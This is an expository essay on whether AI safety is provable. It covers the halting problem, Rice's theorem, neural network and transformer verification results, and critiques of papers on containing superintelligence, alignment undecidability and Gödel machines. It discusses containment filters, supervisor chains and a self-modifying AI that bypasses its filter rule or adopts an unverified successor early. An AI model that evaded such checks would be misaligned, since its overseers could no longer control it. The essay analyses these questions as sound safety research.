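The program that tests for divisibility is safe because n³ − n equals (n − 1) × n × (n + 1). Among three consecutive whole numbers, at least one is even and one is divisible by 3, so their product is always divisible by 6. The program that tests for primes fails at the next input, 40, because 40² + 40 + 41 is 1,681, or 41 × 41. Someone who wrote the divisibility program on purpose would probably have known the factorisation, which is most of the proof. The search kept both programs only because they passed the same forty tests, so anyone who wants a proof has to discover the factorisation independently.

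The reasons can disappear even when a person wrote the program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) describes a correct program, a few lines long, that reads a number and adds 1 to it. When the program is compiled without optimisation, the verifier loses track of the fact that one value is an address and rejects the program. The error message points to the instruction that needed this fact, not to the earlier one where the verifier lost it, so the programmer has to reconstruct the missing argument by hand. Proof-carrying code avoids this by sending the argument along with the program.

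Training is also a search, which adjusts a neural network to improve its score on examples without recording why the network should behave well on other examples. A self-improving AI that designs its successor and understands the design can supply a proof for others to check, but if it finds its successor by training or trial and error, it may know no more than we do about why the successor works.

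The AI could search for programs and proofs together, and discard every program without a proof. But each attempt would then take more computation, and in the benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, proofs were much harder for language models to write than code. The search will sometimes discard a better program because it did not find the proof in time.

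## Finite computers and neural networks

Some people argue that the halting problem and Rice's theorem do not apply to real computers because both assume unlimited memory. This is correct for a closed machine of fixed size, but determining whether such a machine will halt or behave in a given way can still take far too long.

### A machine that must repeat itself

Powell used this reply against Clark in 2009, summarising a proof from a published paper. Suppose a machine has b bits of state, counting its memory and everything else inside it that affects what it does next. It then has at most 2^b possible states. If the machine is deterministic and receives nothing from outside, its present state determines the next one, so once it repeats a state, it loops forever. A machine that has not halted after 2^b steps must have repeated a state, so it never will halt. For example, a two-bit machine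 has only the states 00, 01, 10 and 11. If it has not halted after four steps, it has gone through a sequence of five states, counting the first, so at least one of them occurred twice.

Powell's post wrongly gives the number of memory states as the number of bits squared. For one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, squaring gives about 67 million. The correct number is 2^8,192, or about 10^2,466. A computer running at 10^18 steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed fewer than 10^36 steps by now.

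The mistake matters because Powell went on to argue that the method is practical, which the paper had conceded it was not. He thought a single function using a few mebibytes of memory would have "terabytes or less of possible states". Squaring the number of bits in one mebibyte gives about 70 trillion, which fits his estimate, but the true number of states for one mebibyte has more than two and a half million digits.

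The paper also describes the method as needing a gigantic memory, because in its version an observer marks off every state the machine has been in. But the observer can count steps instead, which leaves time as the obstacle. A counter of b bits overflows after exactly 2^b steps, so one extra kilobyte is enough to time a one-kilobyte machine.

### Where the finite argument stops

The argument needs a fixed b, and a self-improving AI might add memory to itself. Asking whether a program outputs H on a computer of *some* size is as undecidable as the original question, because a program that outputs H has used only a finite amount of memory by then. (Trakhtenbrot's theorem is a related result about statements of logic and the class of all finite structures.)

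The observer also has to be larger than the machine it observes. Suppose a checker fitted into b bits and was right about every program that fits into slightly more than b bits. A program of that size could run the checker on its own text and do the opposite of what the checker predicted, as D did earlier. So no method that an AI runs on its own hardware can correctly judge every successor that would fill that hardware, though the AI could still prove particular successors safe.

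Powell's argument also applies only to programs that take no outside input. A controller that reads a sensor may pass through the same state twice without being stuck in a loop, because the next reading may differ. A checker can handle this by listing every state the controller could reach. The earlier controller starts with x = 0, repeatedly adds 2n, and outputs H if x is 7. Suppose it stores x in three bits, so that x returns to 0 after 7. From 0 it can reach 2, 4 and 6, and from those nothing new. Since 7 is not on the list, the controller is safe. With 64 bits, the list would contain about nine quintillion values, but the earlier proof that x stays even would still have three steps.

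### Decidable but intractable

Complexity theory sorts decidable questions by the time or memory that the hardest cases require. In the table below, n is roughly the length of the question, including the program's text.

| Class | What an answer requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | time that grows like a fixed power of n | Does the program output H on a given input within n steps? |
| NP | the same, if someone supplies a hint for each "yes" | Does it do so within n steps on any input? |
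| PSPACE | memory that grows like a fixed power of n, however long it takes | Does it ever output H on a given input, using at most n bits of memory? |
| EXP | time that grows exponentially | Does it output H on a given input within 2^n steps? |
| NEXP | the same, if someone supplies a hint for each "yes" | Does it do so within 2^n steps on any input? |
| EXPSPACE | memory that grows exponentially | Does it ever output H on a given input, using at most 2^n bits of memory? |

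Each example is *complete* for its class, meaning it is at least as hard as every other question in the class. In the NP example, the hint is the input that makes the program output H. Anyone with that input can quickly confirm that the program is unsafe, but there may be no short evidence that a program is safe. Questions with short evidence for "no" instead of "yes" form the class *co-NP*.

Most researchers believe that NP-complete questions take exponential time in the worst case, but nobody has proved it. The EXP example has been proved to take exponential time, and the proof is essentially the diagonal argument with a time limit added. So the diagonal argument still works on finite machines, but it rules out only fast general methods.

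These are worst cases, and real programs often have structure that makes them easier to check. Powell suggested separating the parts of a program that handle input and output, testing the smallest remaining components directly, and then testing the parts that combine them. This can work when a component has few enough possible inputs to test them all, however many states its memory has. A function that reads four bytes has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, and a computer can try them all if each run is short. A function that reads sixteen bytes has about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to try.

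Larger components need proofs, and engineers can keep these manageable by giving each function a *contract*, which states what the function requires and guarantees. A verifier can then check each function against the contracts of the functions it calls, without re-examining their code. In *ConVer* (2026), language models write the contracts. On 24 hard programs, this method together with a preliminary abstraction step succeeded in up to 62% of cases, against 42% for the underlying verifier alone. In a separate set of 11 programs, all three language models failed on four because these needed complicated invariants involving several functions at once.

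### Checking a network case by case

A *feed-forward* neural network has no loops, so it always finishes. Each node takes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer and applies a simple function to it, often the *ReLU*, which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0.

For example, suppose a network takes a number x between −1 and 1. One node computes ReLU(x), another computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum. We want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each node is either active and outputs its input, or inactive and outputs 0. Once we know which nodes are active, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest value over a range. A network with n ReLU nodes has at most 2^n combinations of active and inactive nodes, so we can always find the answer by checking them all.

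It is usually quicker to start with rough bounds. Each node in the example gives a number between 0 and 1, so the sum is at most 2, which is too loose. We therefore split the problem into two cases. When x ≥ 0, the second node gives 0, so the sum is at most 1. The same holds for x ≤ 0 with the nodes exchanged, which completes the proof. Splitting a problem only when the bounds are too loose is called *branch and bound*.

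Bounds on separate nodes, like those on separate values in eBPF programs, ignore how the nodes are related. If two nodes hold x and −x, with x between −1 and 1, their sum is always 0, but separate bounds show only that it lies between −2 and 2. Many verifiers use *zonotopes* to reduce this problem. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as all the points reachable from a centre by moving up to a fixed distance along each of several directions. In this example, moving along a single direction changes the two nodes by opposite amounts, so their sum stays 0. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually stop before splitting every case and so give up completeness.

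*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. It also introduced a verifier that splits cases only when it has to, and tested it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, and so up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns of active and inactive nodes. The verifier still proved several properties, for example that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Earlier specialised tools had handled networks with a single layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

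### What verifiers can prove in 2026

Verification has become much faster since then. The original ACAS Xu checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. An annual competition now gives verifiers 116 seconds for each. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, whose networks ranged from about 100 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) to 138 million:

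| Network | Parameters | What a verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate's safety conditions hold in every state within set limits |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of speed and position |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | Tiny changes to an image do not change its label |
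| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one or more pixels do not change an image's label |

The best verifier, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions (94%) in the main part of the competition. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to the other 1,182. The runner-up settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant.

The 94% needs careful interpretation. Nearly a third of the questions concern text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters, while only 18 concern VGG16. But some questions are deliberately difficult, because their creators removed images that simpler methods could already handle.

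The properties verified for controllers and image classifiers differ more than the sizes of the networks do. A property of a controller can cover every situation it may encounter, because a handful of numbers describes each situation and engineers can write down which situations are dangerous. Nobody has a formula for "this picture shows a dog", so verifiers of image classifiers usually start from a particular picture and prove that small changes to it would not change the label. Such a proof does not show that the label is right, and it covers only pictures close to the original.

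Designers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. Ordinary classifiers correctly label more than 95% of a standard set of small colour photographs. One classifier in the competition correctly labels 83.5%. For 66% of the set, a verifier can also prove that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 of the brightness range won't alter the label. Another classifier, trained to resist changes of up to 8/255, correctly labels 57.2%, and a verifier can also prove that changes of that size won't alter the label for 35.5%.

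Verifiers make mistakes. The organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from one leading tool, 58 from another and one from the winner. A tool that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, which the organisers can run, but a tool need not supply a proof when it claims that a property holds. The organisers hope to require such proofs eventually, as proof-carrying code does. Many tools also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so a network verified as safe by a narrow margin may still violate the property when it runs.

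### Language models and their contexts

Most current language models are *transformers*, networks that read a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. A mechanism called *attention* lets each position in the sequence use information from others. To write text, the model adds the predicted token to the sequence and runs again.

Verifying a model's individual predictions is a finite problem, because the model has a fixed vocabulary and a limited *context window*, the number of tokens it can read at once. But a vocabulary of 50,000 and a window of 1,000 tokens allow about 10^4,699 different contexts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every context, so practical verification needs inputs with a known structure, such as a simple grammar.

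Verifiers that analyze a model's internals have also made little progress. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves bounds on attention in GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The proofs cover one early layer at a time, for small changes around a few sample inputs. They don't establish anything about the text GPT-2 generates. Some current models are thousands of times larger.

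### When a text generator is Turing-complete

Many papers claim that transformers are *Turing-complete*, meaning that they can carry out any computation a Turing machine can. A critic might conclude that Rice's theorem applies to language models in full. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that the proofs typically let the context window or numerical precision grow with the input. That amounts to using a different transformer for each input length, whereas a company deploys one transformer with a fixed window and precision.

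What a fixed transformer can compute then depends on how the software around it handles a text that no longer fits in the window:

- If it replaces older text with a short summary, the system has a constant amount of working memory, however long the input is.
- If it keeps the whole text in a queue, with the model reading from the front and adding tokens at the back, the memory is proportional to the length of the input.
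- If it can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete, even if the transformer contributes nothing.

A transformer's context window acts as its memory. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (2025) gives an exact version of this correspondence for transformers whose precision stays fixed as the window grows. If the window grows polynomially with the input's length, these transformers can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

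In *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that no single transformer with fixed precision can do arithmetic correctly on expressions of every length, because rounding eventually erases differences that matter. But they show that an *agent*, in which transformers work in a loop with a memory and a few simple tools that only move text and check when to stop, can imitate any Turing machine one step at a time. In a small experiment with three language models, such a loop raised accuracy on sums with 30 operations by 18 to 35 percentage points.

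So if an agent's memory can grow without limit, no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it is safe, because an agent could be instructed to run M on w and output H if M halts. On a computer with a fixed disk, Powell's argument applies again, with an enormous b. In either case, a particular agent may have a short proof of safety, like the interpreter whose outer program replaced every H with 0.

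### How hard it is to verify a transformer

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, 2024) studied transformers that read a text once and accept or reject it. If accepting counts as outputting H, such a transformer is safe when it accepts no text. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every transformer in an idealised class, whether it accepts at least one text, even though each one always finishes. The difficulty arises because there are infinitely many possible texts.

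A limit on the length of the text makes the question decidable. It is then NP-complete if we measure the size of the problem by the number of tokens allowed, but NEXP-complete if we measure it by the number of digits in the limit (seven for a million tokens). Fixed precision also makes the question decidable, even with no limit on length, but the question can still be at least as hard as any problem in NEXP.

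*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that an even harder case arises for a simplified transformer in which attention always picks out a single position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, because a transformer whose size grows only as a fixed power of N can count up to 2^(2^N). For N = 10 this is about 10^308. The shortest text that triggers the forbidden output can be that long, so a transformer might pass every test anyone could run and still be unsafe in this sense.

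Nobody could ever type in such a text, so short inputs matter more in practice, but checking those can be hard too. According to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026), proving that a transformer never gives a certain output on inputs of limited length is co-NP-complete even with only two attention layers. A different architecture does not necessarily help. *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models* (2025) proves that the corresponding question is undecidable in general for state space models, an alternative to transformers.

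All these results concern whole classes of networks, and the hard cases in the proofs are networks designed to count or to imitate a machine. Training may produce networks that are much easier to verify, but there is little evidence either way. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) reports only a few known works on verifying transformers, and says that general positive results about decidability "have yet to be explored".

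None of this matters much for the literal version of H, because an engineer can guarantee that a language model never outputs a particular token by removing that token from the list the software picks from. This works for a model of any size but, like the earlier filter for H, it does not stop the model from conveying the same thing in other words.

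## Later theorems on undecidable containment and alignment

The critics on the mailing lists seldom stated a theorem. Several researchers have since done so, which makes it easier to find the assumption behind each conclusion. The best-known argument is in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), which newspapers often reported as a proof that nobody can design a safe superintelligence.

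### Containment and the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues define a superintelligent machine as one that runs a program R on the state of the world, D, and acts on the world according to the output, R(D). They call the machine *containable* if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict that R(D) will harm humans, and lets it act otherwise.

Containment then requires a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always halts and correctly determines whether running R on D would harm humans. To show that no such procedure exists, they write a program called HaltHarm. It takes any Turing machine T and any input I, and does the following:

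1. Run T on I.
2. Run HarmHumans, a routine that harms humans and takes a finite time.

T can't harm anyone while it runs, because it is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the procedure Harm would solve the halting problem. HaltHarm is the earlier program Q with HarmHumans in place of H.

Q has the texts of M and w built into it, so every choice of M and w gives a different program, whereas HaltHarm is a single program that receives T and I as input. A designer who chose HaltHarm would have only one program to analyze, but would still have no general method for telling which inputs were dangerous.

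To apply this to a superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that R can simulate a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program), that D includes every input such a machine could receive, and that R's language contains the operation HarmHumans. This assumption is too weak to support their conclusion, because a program that can simulate every Turing machine need not harm anyone when the simulation ends. The earlier interpreter, whose outer program replaces every H with 0, can run any program, yet we know in advance that it never outputs H. For the proof to work, the machine must both run any program it receives as input and carry out the harmful step when that program reaches it. Web browsers, for example, run programs from strangers but are designed to prevent those programs from deleting the user's files.

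The definition of containment also requires the control strategy to allow every harmless run. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in practice we must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But those errors can all consist of judging harmless machines harmful, as they do for a sound verifier.

Because HarmHumans is an explicit operation in this model, a monitor that looks one step ahead can stop R when it reaches that operation, without having to predict harm. Real harm isn't labelled this way, which is a much better reason to worry about containment than the halting problem.

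Alfonseca and colleagues reject formal verification on the grounds that it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. They argue that superintelligent machines would use Turing-complete languages and take in the state of the world, which seems unavoidable if they are to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. But the verified kernel seL4 is written mostly in C, which has no such restrictions, and its guarantees hold whatever programs people run on it. A designer can therefore write a provable program in an unrestricted language. Describing the state of the world well enough to prove anything about it is much harder, but that difficulty has little to do with whether the language is Turing-complete.

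Alfonseca and colleagues also compare containment with the *busy beaver* problem, which asks which n-state Turing machine writes the most symbols on a blank tape before halting. When they wrote, the best known five-state machine dated from 1989 and halted after 47,176,870 steps. About 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. They thought it reasonable to assume that a superintelligent machine, with far more states, would be even harder to judge.

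In 2024, an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a machine-checked proof that the 1989 machine was the champion. This is consistent with undecidability, which allows an answer for each n but requires ever more complicated methods as n grows. The comparison with superintelligence is weaker because, as with Clark's Goldbach program, a bigger machine is not always harder to predict.

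### A program that prints "I am not dangerous"

In February 2021, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge published a reply that gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. This program is easy to predict, so any argument that all programs are unpredictable must be wrong. The reply compares the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but some statements, such as Pythagoras' theorem, can still be proved.

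The example does not by itself refute Alfonseca and colleagues, because they assume a machine that can run any program. CSER acknowledges this but answers that engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that it would not need to, because the problems we want it to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also carry out any program in principle, but people choose what to calculate for a reason.

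Designers don't have to forbid an AI from running arbitrary subroutines. AI agents that write and run their own code are already common, and they would be much less useful without this ability. Designers can allow it as long as a reliable filter, like the one around the interpreter, stands between the subroutines and the outside world. The main difficulty is building such a filter for an advanced AI.

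CSER also claims that it takes "deliberate effort" to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That may be true, but it takes little effort to write one whose outcome nobody can currently predict, such as one that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. CSER does warn that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

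### Traits that depend on speed

Alfonseca and colleagues also claim that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived. They derive this from Rice's theorem, which they state as covering any non-trivial property of a Turing machine, omitting the condition that the property must be semantic. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, by the physicist Matthew Fox, shows why the omission matters.

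Fox first assumes that no physical process can compute a function that a Turing machine can't, even one that involves throwing quantum particles into a black hole and decoding its radiation. If so, the limits of computability apply to every AI, however intelligent. He then defines a *trait* as any set of Turing machines, and calls a trait syntactic if it is not semantic.

Rice's theorem applies only to semantic properties. Combining undecidable semantic properties with "and" or "or" produces another undecidable property, unless the combination is trivial. But a syntactic property, such as whether a Turing machine has ten states, may be decidable.

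Fox suspects that intelligence is a syntactic trait, because it depends on speed. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people might have been less willing to call it intelligent. Suppose an intelligent machine must answer every input of length n within t(n) steps, for some computable function t. For each machine that meets this limit, another machine computes the same function but wastes enough time to exceed it. The first machine can be intelligent and the slower one cannot, even though they give the same answers. Rice's theorem then does not apply, and Fox concludes that nobody has proved intelligence undecidable.

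He is right that the argument from Rice's theorem is invalid. (The theorem about harm survives, because it reduces directly from the halting problem and doesn't use Rice's theorem.) But a time limit is not enough to make intelligence decidable. Take an intelligent machine F that is comfortably within the limit, and build a machine G that does the following with an input of length n:

1. Run M on w for n steps.
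2. If M has halted, output 0.
3. Otherwise, answer as F would.

If M never halts, G gives the same answers as F after a short delay. If M halts after a thousand steps, G outputs 0 on every input of length a thousand or more. So if our definition of intelligence allows the delay but excludes a machine that outputs 0 on every long input, an algorithm that decided intelligence would also decide halting. We can avoid this by judging machines only on inputs up to a fixed length, since a checker could then try them all within the time limit.

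Fox also gives a way to prove that some syntactic traits are undecidable. He divides the machines that have a trait into those whose equivalents all share it and those with at least one equivalent that lacks it. If the first group is not empty and the second is finite but not empty, the trait is undecidable. If it were decidable, we could remove the finite list of exceptions and decide a semantic trait, which Rice's theorem rules out. This test does not apply to intelligence if the definition includes a time limit, because every machine then has equivalents that are too slow.

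### Alignment with halting built in

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) prove an impossibility theorem and propose a way to avoid it. *Scientific Reports* published a version in 2025. They distinguish *outer alignment*, specifying what we want from an AI, from *inner alignment*, ensuring that the AI does it. They assume that we have already solved outer alignment by writing a *judge*, a program that examines an input and the AI's output and either approves or rejects the output. An AI model is aligned if the judge would approve its output for every input.

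No verifier can determine for every model whether it is aligned. The informal proof uses a model that, like the earlier program D, runs the verifier on its own code and does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building alignment into a model's architecture instead of checking an arbitrary model afterwards. A designer would start with a finite set of models and operations proven to be aligned, and could combine them into infinitely many models that are also provably aligned.

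Their example is a neural network, in which each layer finishes its calculation in a fixed time, so any finite stack of layers does too. But alignment doesn't always carry over. Suppose the judge approves an output if it differs from the input by at most 1. A model that adds 1 to its input is aligned. If we feed its output into a second copy of the model, the result differs from the original input by 2, and the judge rejects it. The property of never outputting H does carry over, because only the last model in the chain produces the final output. The designer therefore has to prove that each operation preserves the property that matters, and nobody knows which operations would preserve friendliness.

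Melo and colleagues' other method is to run the judge on every output and replace any it rejects with one it approves. This is the filter for H with a more sophisticated test. It works for any model that always halts, though the replacement may not be very useful. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge.

They propose that every AI system be guaranteed to halt, and they claim that this makes alignment and other non-trivial properties decidable. That is true if every input is L bits long, because a checker can try all 2^L inputs. They suggest 2^80 as a tractable time limit. A computer that performed 10^18 checks a second could try every 80-bit input in two weeks, but 80 bits is only about ten characters of text.

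If an input can have any length, halting is not enough, as the earlier program that runs M for n steps demonstrates.

The claim is more defensible for an agent that receives its input gradually. Suppose the agent reads one bit at a time from an endless stream and always stops, whatever it reads. Then there must be a longest possible run. If there weren't, at least one choice of first bit would allow arbitrarily long runs. We could choose that bit, then choose a second bit in the same way, and so on, producing a stream on which the agent never stopped. This contradicts our assumption. So a checker can explore every possible sequence of bits until the agent stops, and the search is certain to end.

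The program that runs M for n steps does not fit this description, because it needs a signal that the number n is complete and would keep reading forever if the signal never came. Guaranteed halting therefore makes alignment decidable for agents that halt on every endless stream, but not for programs that are only guaranteed to halt on every finite input. Even in the first case, the search may be too long to finish, since an agent that reads 100 bits at each of a thousand steps has 2^100,000 possible histories.

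Melo and colleagues suggest using a counter to enforce the final state. This is awkward for systems meant to keep running, such as a power grid controller. An operator could restart the controller every night, and if it always started in the same state, a proof about one day would cover every day. But if the controller kept notes from previous days, the proof would have to cover every set of notes it might have written. The designer would then need an invariant, as they would for a program that never stops.

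### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and computers of every size

Powell replied to Clark that real computers are finite, so a checker can in principle try all their states. A theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950 limits what this reply can achieve. It concerns *first-order logic*, whose sentences describe objects and the relations between them, using phrases like "for every object" and "there is an object". A *finite structure* is a finite collection of objects with relations between them. For example, the sentence "every person in the room knows somebody older" is false in every finite structure with at least one person, because somebody must be the oldest or tied for oldest.

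Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can determine, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether some finite structure makes it true. The proof turns a computation into a sentence. Imagine the complete record of a machine's run as a table, with one row for each step and one column for each square of the tape. For any machine M, we can write a sentence with these requirements:

- In the first row, M is in its starting state and the tape is blank.
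- Each later row follows from the previous one by M's rules.
- In some row, M has halted.

If M halts, the record of its run is a finite structure that makes the sentence true. If M never halts, no finite structure can make it true. So an algorithm that could decide whether such a structure exists would solve the halting problem.

If a sentence is true in some finite structure, a search through larger and larger structures will eventually find one. But no procedure can confirm every sentence that is true in *all* finite structures. If we express "this AI is safe on this hardware" as a sentence, we can check any given computer by exhaustive search, but no general method can confirm every case in which an AI is safe on computers of all sizes.

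This matters only if someone needs to verify all finite configurations. A company that runs an AI on particular computers needs a guarantee only for those. To allow for upgrades, it can set a maximum size, which still leaves a finite number of cases. An AI that might add memory to itself without limit needs a guarantee for every size, but that is a single claim about one program and may have a short proof.

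For example, the earlier controller never outputs H because x is always even and 7 is odd. On a computer that stores x in k bits, x wraps around past 2^k − 1, which subtracts a multiple of 2^k. Since 2^k is even, x stays even. The same proof therefore covers every k, so nobody has to check each size separately.

### Will the next version be safe?

If we set aside the limits of finite memory, a critic can also apply Rice's theorem to self-modification. Suppose a rule turns the text of each program into the text of its successor. Under one such rule, the successor ignores its own input and runs the old program on input 0. It outputs H if the old program outputs 1, and 0 if the old program outputs anything else.

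Now suppose the old program runs M on w, discards the output, and prints 1 if M halts. This program is safe because it never outputs H, but its successor is safe only if M never halts. So even when we know a program is safe, no algorithm can determine in every case whether its successor will be.

The result also holds for many other rules. If the successor's behaviour depends only on what the old program computes, then whether a program stays safe under the rule is a semantic property, so by Rice's theorem it is undecidable unless all programs have it or none do. A program can also defeat a predictor in the way D defeats a verifier, by running the predictor to see whether its own successor will be safe and then turning into a successor that makes the prediction false.

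A program that keeps changing can still have a lasting guarantee if its designer chooses a suitable rule for producing successors. For example, any rule becomes safe if it has a final step that puts the filter for H around each successor, provided that the AI can't bypass the rule.

A designer could also require each new version of the AI to come with a proof that it is safe, and keep the old version running until a checker has accepted the proof. If the AI switches to the new version early, nobody will know whether that version is safe while the check is still running.

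Passing repeated tests does not guarantee that a program is safe. Suppose version t of a program answers correctly on inputs from 0 to t and outputs H on all larger numbers. Testing each version t only on inputs from 0 to t would find no errors, even though every version is unsafe. Someone who reads the program can see the problem at once.

Another proposal is to have one AI supervise another. The usual objection is that the supervisor must be at least as capable as the AI it supervises, or the AI could do harm that the supervisor would not recognise. But a supervisor that capable needs a supervisor of its own, so the last one remains unverified however many we add.

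This is a serious objection if the supervisor has to work out by itself what the other AI will do. A proof checker does not have to do this, so the chain can end with one, provided people have independent reasons to trust the checker and its axioms.

### Who has the burden of proof?

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* that AI safety researchers have skipped a normal step in computer science, checking that a problem is solvable before investing in solving it. He writes that nobody has published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that humans can control highly capable AI, and he argues that such control is impossible. In his view, we can at best make AI safer but never completely safe, which is not good enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

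Yampolskiy concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. He points out that if we could control such a system, we could also control simpler ones. But failure in the worst case would not show that simpler systems are uncontrollable, and he agrees that we can completely verify a program that plays noughts and crosses. He leaves the cases in between for future work.

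He also quotes Yudkowsky's answer to people who declare Friendly AI impossible, which is that their claim covers every possible design for a mind, so a single counterexample would refute it. (Yampolskiy's opening quotations include a much younger Yudkowsky insisting, "You can't prove an AI correct. It's impossible!") The lack of a proof that control is possible is therefore not evidence that it is impossible. Researchers also don't always need such a proof before they start. They usually show that a problem can be solved by solving it, as Klein and colleagues did when they verified seL4.

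Anyone who proposes to switch on a particular powerful AI should have to show that it is safe enough, because other people will suffer if it is not. This would be true even if the halting problem were decidable.

What a designer can still prove depends on the class of systems that each theorem covers:

| Theorem | Systems covered | What a designer who picks one system can still prove |
|---|---|---|
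| Harm is undecidable (Alfonseca and colleagues) | All programs and inputs, including a single program that runs any other and then does harm | A machine that runs any program, but filters its output, never performs a listed forbidden operation |
| Rice's theorem for traits (*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*) | All Turing machines, if the trait is non-trivial and depends only on the function computed | A particular machine has the trait, if there is a proof for that machine |
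| Alignment is undecidable (Melo and colleagues) | All AI models, given a judge that approves some outputs and rejects others | A model that always halts, with the judge as a filter, never gives an output that the judge rejects |
| Truth in all finite structures is undecidable (Trakhtenbrot) | All sentences of first-order logic | One program is safe on computers of every size, if an invariant such as "x is even" holds on all of them |
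| Continued safety is undecidable (Rice's theorem applied to successors) | All programs under a fixed rule of self-modification that keeps some of them safe and makes others unsafe | Every successor is safe under a rule that the designer has chosen for this purpose |

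## From undecidability to the Löbian obstacle

Suppose a program replaces itself only when it has a proof that the successor is safe. Rice's theorem allows this, and implies only that the program will sometimes reject a safe successor. It then keeps its old version and misses an improvement, but this does no harm.

The harder problem is the successor's later changes. A useful successor would keep improving itself under the same rule, so a proof that it is safe has to cover rewrites nobody has thought of yet. The obvious way to cover them is to argue that the successor will also make only changes it has proved safe. But that argument relies on the successor's proofs being right, and a formal system cannot prove that its own proofs are right.

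### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, had designed a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite would be useful. He was concerned with performance rather than safety. The machine is designed to maximise a utility function, typically its expected total reward over its remaining lifetime.

Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. One deals with the outside world and can use any ordinary learning method, while the other searches for proofs. The axioms describe the hardware, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the machine's own initial code. The proof searcher looks for a replacement program together with a proof of this statement, for some time t in the near future:

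*Switching to the replacement at time t gives higher utility than continuing with the present software.*

When the machine finds such a proof, it waits until time t and then runs the replacement, which may overwrite any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The machine only needs to prove which utility is higher, without calculating either one. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of a subroutine is worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber also imagines a robot that has an empty fridge at 8 p.m., half an hour before the shops close. It can prove that it should set off now and work out the best route on the way.

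The rule takes later improvements into account, because continuing with the present software includes continuing the search and adopting any better replacement it would find. Adopting a replacement that passes the test is therefore better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls this "globally optimal", which somewhat overstates it, because the comparison is only with what this searcher would find, not with every program that someone could write.

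His theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistency is not quite enough. An axiom could wrongly state that pressing a certain lever earns a reward without contradicting any other axiom. The machine might then use that axiom to prove that it should delete most of its software and press the lever forever.

Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful. Even unlimited computing power would not change this, and a real machine must also ignore improvements whose proofs take too long to find. In a 2006 revision of the paper, he rightly answers "Not at all" to the question of whether Rice's theorem is a problem, because the machine passes over undecidable cases.

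He is less convincing when he adds that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "humans cannot do much either". Humans can test the rewrite, as the AI in the earlier discussion of runaway improvement did with its thousand sample tasks.

Trying things out may also be much quicker than searching for a proof. The proof searcher works in rounds and divides each round's time among many small proof-generating programs, according to probabilities set in advance. Suppose the program that would find the right proof needs only 1,024 steps but has a probability of 2^−20, or about one in a million. It finishes in round 30, by which time the search may have used two billion steps. The machine could eventually replace this searcher with a better one, but it would have to use the slow searcher to find the first replacement.

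Recent programs named after the Gödel machine rely on tests. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, study coding agents that edit their own code and report that an agent's benchmark score does not match its potential for further self-improvement. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a version in which the tests get harder as the agent improves.

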